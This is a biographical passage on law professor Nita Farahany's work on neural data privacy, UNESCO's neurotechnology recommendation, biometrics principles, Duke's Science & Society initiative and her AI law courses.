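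In September 2023 the Uniform Law Commission's leaders paused the drafting because they saw no prospect of agreement. The states kept the old act, and Farahany's work as reporter produced no new statute. Publishing a text that half the states rejected would probably have been worse, since the main benefit of a uniform act is that states define death the same way.

### A uniform law on mental privacy

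Governor Roy Cooper appointed Farahany to North Carolina's delegation to the Uniform Law Commission in 2022. As a commissioner, she could vote on drafts, which reporters write but cannot vote on.

She has since chaired its study committee on mental privacy. States have begun to regulate brain data separately. In *Your Brain, Their Rules*, a review of that year's bills, the law firm Cooley (2026) found that state legislators have not agreed on how to define neural data. A company that sells the same headband in every state could therefore have to treat the same recording differently in each.

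In an introduction to an interview with her, The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* described Farahany as leading work on a proposal for how states should regulate neural privacy. The project is at an earlier stage than that suggests. The Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* page lists a committee called "Mental Privacy, Cognitive Biometrics, and Neural Data" and explains that study committees recommend whether the Commission should draft a law at all. If this committee recommends a law and the Commission agrees, a drafting committee would still have to write the text, the commissioners would have to approve it, and each legislature would have to pass it. The Commission's project on the Determination of Death Act got past the study stage but still failed.

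The committee's name suggests that Farahany would like such a law to cover more than neural data. "Cognitive biometrics" is close to the term she and her co-authors used in 2024, when they argued that protecting neural data alone was too narrow.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

Farahany has had more success at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In November 2023 its 194 member states decided to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. The director-general appointed 24 experts to write the first draft, according to UNESCO's *First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group*. Farahany led the group with Hervé Chneiweiss, a French neuroscientist.

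UNESCO scheduled consultations for May to July 2024, and the experts were to meet again in August to work the responses into their draft. UNESCO received more than 8,000 contributions, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. Governments then took over and negotiated the text word by word into 2025, so the final version is as much their work as the experts'.

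The Recommendation covers neural data and also other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance. This is in substance the category that Farahany had argued for. A brochure that the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO published in January 2026 sets out what governments should do:

- **Personal data:** Require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies.
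- **Work:** Keep the use of neurotechnology strictly voluntary, consult workers before introducing it, and stop employers from using the data for purposes the workers have not agreed to.
- **Children:** Allow medical uses and others with a good scientific justification, such as help with learning difficulties, but not devices meant to improve the performance of healthy children.
- **Consumer products:** Make it easy to opt out of neural sensors in products such as earbuds and smart glasses.

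Governments should also ban both marketing to people while they sleep and the manipulative use of neural data in recommendation systems, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

The workplace rule seems stricter than Farahany's own view, since she accepts some fatigue monitoring by employers. Under the Recommendation, a truck driver could refuse the headband or take it off later. The consent rule is looser than it first appears, because "another legal basis" could include a statute that lets the government collect brain data without consent.

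Delegates adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025, but accounts differ about the day. Lennon (2025), in *Mind over machine* for UN News, reported that they formally adopted it on November 5. The three national commissions give November 11, and Covington gives November 12. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK commission, says it also took effect on November 12. The dates probably differ because UNESCO's General Conference usually approves a text in committee before voting on it in a full session.

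The Recommendation is not binding. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit such texts to their national authorities within a year, but not to act on them. The United States has less reason than most to act, since it announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Still, Covington's lawyers think legislators could use the text as a starting point and regulators could cite it when enforcing existing privacy laws. They note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on artificial intelligence partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

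### Principles for biometrics

Farahany is also drafting principles on biometric technology for the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its European counterpart, the European Law Institute. The two institutes launched the project in 2024 with Farahany as the American reporter and Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham as the European one, according to The ALI Adviser. In June 2025 the American institute announced in *Co-Reporter Named for Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* that Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University would serve alongside Farahany. It said the project would take two years and end in a book. Farahany was still a reporter in January 2026, according to the American institute's notice of an interview with her, *“Privacy of the Mind” with Farahany and Solove*.

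The project's aim is to say when people should be allowed to use biometric technologies and process the resulting data. The European Law Institute says in *ALI-ELI Project on Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* that the work will examine what the technologies can do and whether the conclusions people draw from the data are scientifically valid. Validity matters a great deal for mental states, because it is much harder to check a system meant to detect boredom or dishonesty than one that matches a face to a passport photograph.

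Farahany told Biometric Update, in *Legal scholars developing guidance for biometrics legislation*, that the first task was to define the key terms and classify the systems, technologies and data. She had begun in much the same way in 2012, by sorting evidence from the brain into four categories. This time the definitions have to work under both American and European law, which treat privacy quite differently. The participants the American Law Institute lists in *Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* include federal judges, a scientist from the government's standards agency, and Jennifer Lynch, who had testified with Farahany in 2012.

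The finished principles will have no legal force of their own. The American Law Institute is best known for its Restatements, summaries of existing law that American judges often cite. Its Principles more openly recommend what the law should be, and this project is mainly for policymakers and legislators, who can adopt as much of it as they like.

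## What has she led at Duke, and how has her work been recognized?

### Duke Science & Society

From 2013 to 2025 Farahany was the founding director of the Duke Initiative for Science & Society, a university-wide program for research and teaching on the ethics, law and policy of new technology. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and doctors from several schools can take part. It is one of 11 such institutes, initiatives and centers at Duke, according to the university's *David Hoffman Named Interim Director of Duke Science & Society*.

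Farahany designed Duke's MA in bioethics and science policy, drawing on her own experience as a student there. Duke had no program that combined science, ethics and policy with law, so she had put one together for herself. She told Duke Law Magazine (2016) that in hindsight she knew which pieces a student needed, and that she wanted to spare others the improvising. From 2015, law students could earn the MA and the JD together in three years, with 75 credits at the law school and 30 in the graduate school. They spent the summer after their first year on a research paper or a placement. Melany Cruz Burgos, one of the first to enroll, went to a federal prosecutor's office in Newark, where one case involved a laboratory that charged for having licensed professionals read blood tests but used unlicensed staff.

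The joint degree was small at first, with seven law students in spring 2016. Ten law professors were taking part in the initiative's research.

Some of the early projects tried to get better science into the courts. Michael Waitzkin, Farahany's deputy and a former litigator, ran a course called the Amicus Lab. An amicus brief is a written argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. The Supreme Court received 82 of them in the Hobby Lobby case about contraception and health insurance, many from groups aligned with one side. Waitzkin wanted judges to have a source with no stake in the outcome. His students wrote papers on three technologies: drawing a suspect's face from DNA, diagnosing brain injury with a form of EEG, and detecting lies with fMRI. The fMRI team concluded that the method was not ready for court, because scientists had linked hundreds of brain regions to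 lying but nobody had shown the tests could reliably catch a liar outside the laboratory. Waitzkin called the course an experiment, partly to see whether courts would acknowledge the work.

In November 2015 the initiative also launched a website that tracked bills and policy proposals involving science. Faculty and students summarized what each proposal would do, who supported and opposed it, how likely it was to pass and the science behind it. They covered food labeling, motorcycle helmets and a bill to protect the wild horses of Corolla, North Carolina. Farahany said the site and the other programs were meant to make Duke a "neutral and educational translator" of science for people who make law and policy.

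Her own research group was SLAPLAB, the Science, Law & Policy Lab. In 2016 it had five teams, each of which was to design a scheme for regulating one new technology, such as 3D printing or self-driving vehicles. The group would then look for principles the schemes had in common. Farahany hoped that regulators could start from those principles, rather than from scratch, when something like gene editing arrived.

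The lab's later projects were closer to her research on genes and brains. Former members described on Duke Science & Society's *SLAPLAB* page include Beatrice Capestany, who had studied how neuroscientific evidence affects sentencing, and Meredith Van Natta, who worked on the use of DNA and biometrics in immigration policy. Farahany was a co-principal investigator on an NIH grant for genomics in immigration from 2018 to 2021. Duke also lists her on Athena, a National Science Foundation institute for AI in computer networks, with funding from 2021 to 2027. Patrick Magee assisted her on Athena as a fellow and later wrote the paper on cognitive biometric data with her.

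For undergraduates the initiative offers courses and other programs. It also hosts the Duke Center on Risk and runs events for the wider community.

### The change of leadership

Farahany's directorship ended in 2025. David Hoffman, a Duke professor of cybersecurity policy who had been Intel's global privacy officer, became interim director on July 1. Duke gave no reason when it announced the change. Edward Balleisen, the vice provost for interdisciplinary studies, credited her with helping to make Duke nationally known for work on bioethics and information technology. Universities usually praise departing directors, so his praise is only modest evidence of what she achieved.

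By then the master's degree had been renamed Applied Ethics & Policy, and Duke later split its leadership between two people. Duke Science & Society's *Sr. Lecturing Fellow and Co-Director of Graduate Studies* (2026), a job posting from January 2026, sought someone to run the technology side, report to Hoffman and work with a co-director for bioethics. On September 8, 2026, Duke announced that Janet Malek and Marc Groman would lead the program, according to Duke Science & Society's *Science & Society News*. Malek, who has long experience advising a Houston hospital on clinical ethics, oversees bioethics and science policy. Groman, a former chief privacy officer of the Federal Trade Commission, oversees technology ethics and innovation policy.

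Both had started before the announcement. Duke Science & Society's staff list, *People*, already included them in July 2026. It had about ten names, and Farahany's was not among them. The list gave Hoffman's title as interim director, while the September announcement gave it as "Director". Duke may have made him permanent, or the writer may only have shortened the title.

Farahany was the initiative's founding director but no longer runs it. Duke University's dated list of her appointments puts the directorship among her previous posts. Many biographies still say she runs the initiative, the master's program or both, and some of the confusion starts at Duke. Her university profile describes her as faculty chair of the MA under its old name, and the SLAPLAB page describes her as director of the whole initiative. In June 2026 she was still a member of the initiative's governing committee of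 faculty and staff, according to Duke Science & Society's *Faculty Governance Committee* page.

### The Cognitive Futures Lab and Duke's AI plans

Her research at Duke now continues under the name Cognitive Futures Lab. The lab studies neurotechnology, AI, brain organoids and the legal and philosophical questions they raise, and it works with academics, companies and policymakers. It overlaps with an older lab, SLAPLAB, whose page lists some current or former Cognitive Futures Lab staff, including Margot Hanley, a postdoctoral researcher.

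Duke Science & Society's *The Cognitive Futures Lab* describes the group as "dedicated to safeguarding cognitive liberty". This role differs from that of the neutral translator of 2015. The lab also promises an evidence-based approach, and researchers can be careful about evidence while holding a firm view. But a group founded to protect a right is more likely to study how to protect it than whether people need it.

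In March 2026 Duke held a two-day conference on cognitive liberty, with speakers on Hindu, Jewish, Islamic, Christian and Confucian thought as well as copyright and criminal justice. The program, in Duke Transformative Ideas' *Cognitive Liberty*, lists Farahany on the opening panel with Jan Christoph Bublitz, the critic of new "neurorights", and as one of three closing respondents.

She has also helped decide how Duke should approach AI. In May 2025 the university named her faculty chair of an advisory group on trustworthy and responsible AI, according to Duke Today's *Provost Launches AI Initiative and Steering Committee* (2025). It was one of four advisory groups, which together with the steering committee above them had more than 60 members.

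The steering committee, which Farahany did not co-chair, worked from June 2025 to January 2026, and Duke announced its report that March in Duke Today's *Report Outlines Framework for University’s Engagement with AI* (2026). The report's recommendations include hiring faculty in key areas, sharing data and computing infrastructure, and setting up permanent bodies to oversee the university's use of AI. The last is the closest to her group's subject. The final report is based on the four groups' own reports, but the summary in Duke University's *AI at Duke Steering Committee Report to the Provost* mentions "principled disagreement" and warns that not every participant endorses every recommendation, so it would be a mistake to credit her with any particular one.

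### A law course for the public

In 2016 Farahany taught courses on the Food and Drug Administration, reproductive technology and science policy. Her main course is now AI Law and Policy, which Duke Law's *364.01 AI Law and Policy* listed as new in fall 2024.

The following year judges and practicing lawyers asked whether they could sit in on the class. Duke refused, she told Spivey Consulting, so after each of the 26 classes in the fall of 2025 she spent a few hours turning the lecture into an interactive version for *Thinking Freely with Nita Farahany*, her online newsletter on Substack. The series covered copyright in training data, the export of computer chips to China, the electricity that data centers use, discrimination by algorithms, and who pays when an AI system causes harm. Paying subscribers also got the assigned readings and could ask questions in an online chat. In November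 2025 TaxProf Blog's *Farahany* recommended the materials to other law teachers, particularly at schools that had not yet begun to address AI.

The fourth class was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify because the developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training. *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models* (Farahany 2025), her written version of the class, describes how she walked in with a paperclip and asked whether it was a weapon or an office supply, since it could puncture somebody's neck or organize papers. She said that if every object with a harmful use needed regulating, the students would have to give up their pens.

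She then divided the class into three teams and gave each a file of evidence and 25 minutes to prepare. One team had to argue that the United States should restrict access to the weights of powerful models, another that it should monitor the models and respond to problems, and the third that it should leave them open. The options came from a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had favored monitoring in 2024.

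Farahany had an objection ready for each team:

- **Restriction:** The students pointed out that governments already control nuclear materials and prescription drugs. She replied that uranium does not improve when somebody copies it, whereas a foreign developer can download a model, make it better and give the improved version away.
- **Monitoring:** Regulators watch for side effects after they approve a drug, so the students thought they could do the same for AI. She imagined a model released in January whose misuse nobody detects until June. If the misuse involved a biological weapon, the victims would already be dead.
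- **Openness:** The internet can do terrible things too, the students said, and the country does not restrict it. She answered that people use open models to make child sexual abuse material, and that anyone defending openness has to face that harm directly.

The class split almost evenly in the final vote. The exercise may have influenced the result as much as the policy did, since every student had just spent half an hour building one side's case. Farahany then suggested they might all have been arguing about the wrong thing, because governments could find training data, computing power or particular uses of AI easier to control than the weights. She told her online readers to argue all three positions in turn, as she had learned to do in high school and college debate. For homework, they had to download a model, run it, modify it and write down what they now believed.

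The method makes it hard to hold an opinion without knowing the best case against it. But writing up a class in a few hours can lead to mistakes. To support her point about uranium, Farahany incorrectly wrote that Chinese researchers had downloaded Meta's Llama model and built DeepSeek from it. DeepSeek trained its main models itself, although it borrowed from Llama's design and later released some smaller models based on Llama.

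She followed the course with an advanced seminar in spring 2026, and again opened a version to the public. The seminar was closer to the subject of her book and covered how the law deals with AI that affects mental privacy, independent thinking and mental health. In one part, students considered the difference between collecting data about someone's body and using it to infer what is in their mind, according to Duke Today's *Nita Farahany Wants to Protect Our Brain Data*. She is due to teach the seminar again in spring 2027, according to Duke Law's *553 Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy*.

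### Her rule on AI in student papers

Farahany lets students brainstorm with AI, but they may not submit even a sentence it has written. She is concerned about what psychologists call cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool. She told Spivey Consulting that students come to law school to learn to think critically, and that they cheat themselves if they hand over that work while still learning to do it. She is less concerned about who wrote a given sentence, and expects people to write more and more with AI.

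The rule is hard to enforce. When she suspects a paper, she runs it through three or four AI detectors and compares the results with her own impression. In one case, all of them flagged a paper that sounded good but had almost no content. When she offered the student a chance to rewrite it, the student admitted using AI. Most cases are less clear. She does not know what to do when a detector rates a paper 40% AI, especially since people who use AI tools a lot begin to write like them. Using several detectors helps less than it might seem, because they can all make the same mistake.

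She calls detection a game of cat and mouse and would rather change the assignments, for example by having students write a brief together, or draft a bill and interview people about it. But her advanced seminar still requires a research paper of at least 25 pages, according to Duke Law.

### Honors and offices

Farahany won the Paul M. Bator Award in 2013. The Federalist Society, an organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers, gave it each year to an outstanding legal academic under 40. She was serving on President Obama's bioethics commission at the time, so her early reputation evidently did not depend on one political camp. She also wrote for The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by mostly libertarian law professors. Her 2015 posts there included one about an employer that had tested workers' DNA to find out who was defecating in its warehouse. A judge ruled the testing unlawful.

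The American Law Institute also elected her a member in 2013, and she is now drafting its principles on biometrics. Election recognizes professional standing in the law, but it is not rare at Duke, where 22 law professors were members by 2016.

In 2020 Farahany became a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the United States. It elected her for her contributions to neuroethics and the responsible development of neuroscience. Six people from Duke were elected that year, according to the university. Duke's law school gave her its Distinguished Teaching Award in 2021, before she had taught any of the AI courses. The fellowship is the more unusual honor for a law professor, because most fellows are scientists or engineers.

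Her colleagues in neuroethics also chose her as president of their main professional body, the International Neuroethics Society, and she served from 2019 to 2021.

She co-founded the Journal of Law and the Biosciences, which Duke, Harvard and Stanford run together and Oxford University Press publishes. It gave scholars in a young field a place for work that might have been too scientific for a law review and too legal for a science journal. Her count of court opinions that mention neuroscience appeared there in 2016. Editors of specialist journals often publish in them, but the journal's name is then a weaker outside endorsement of the work. Duke's profile describes her as a co-editor-in-chief, but only in its outdated introductory text, which is weak evidence that she holds the post today.
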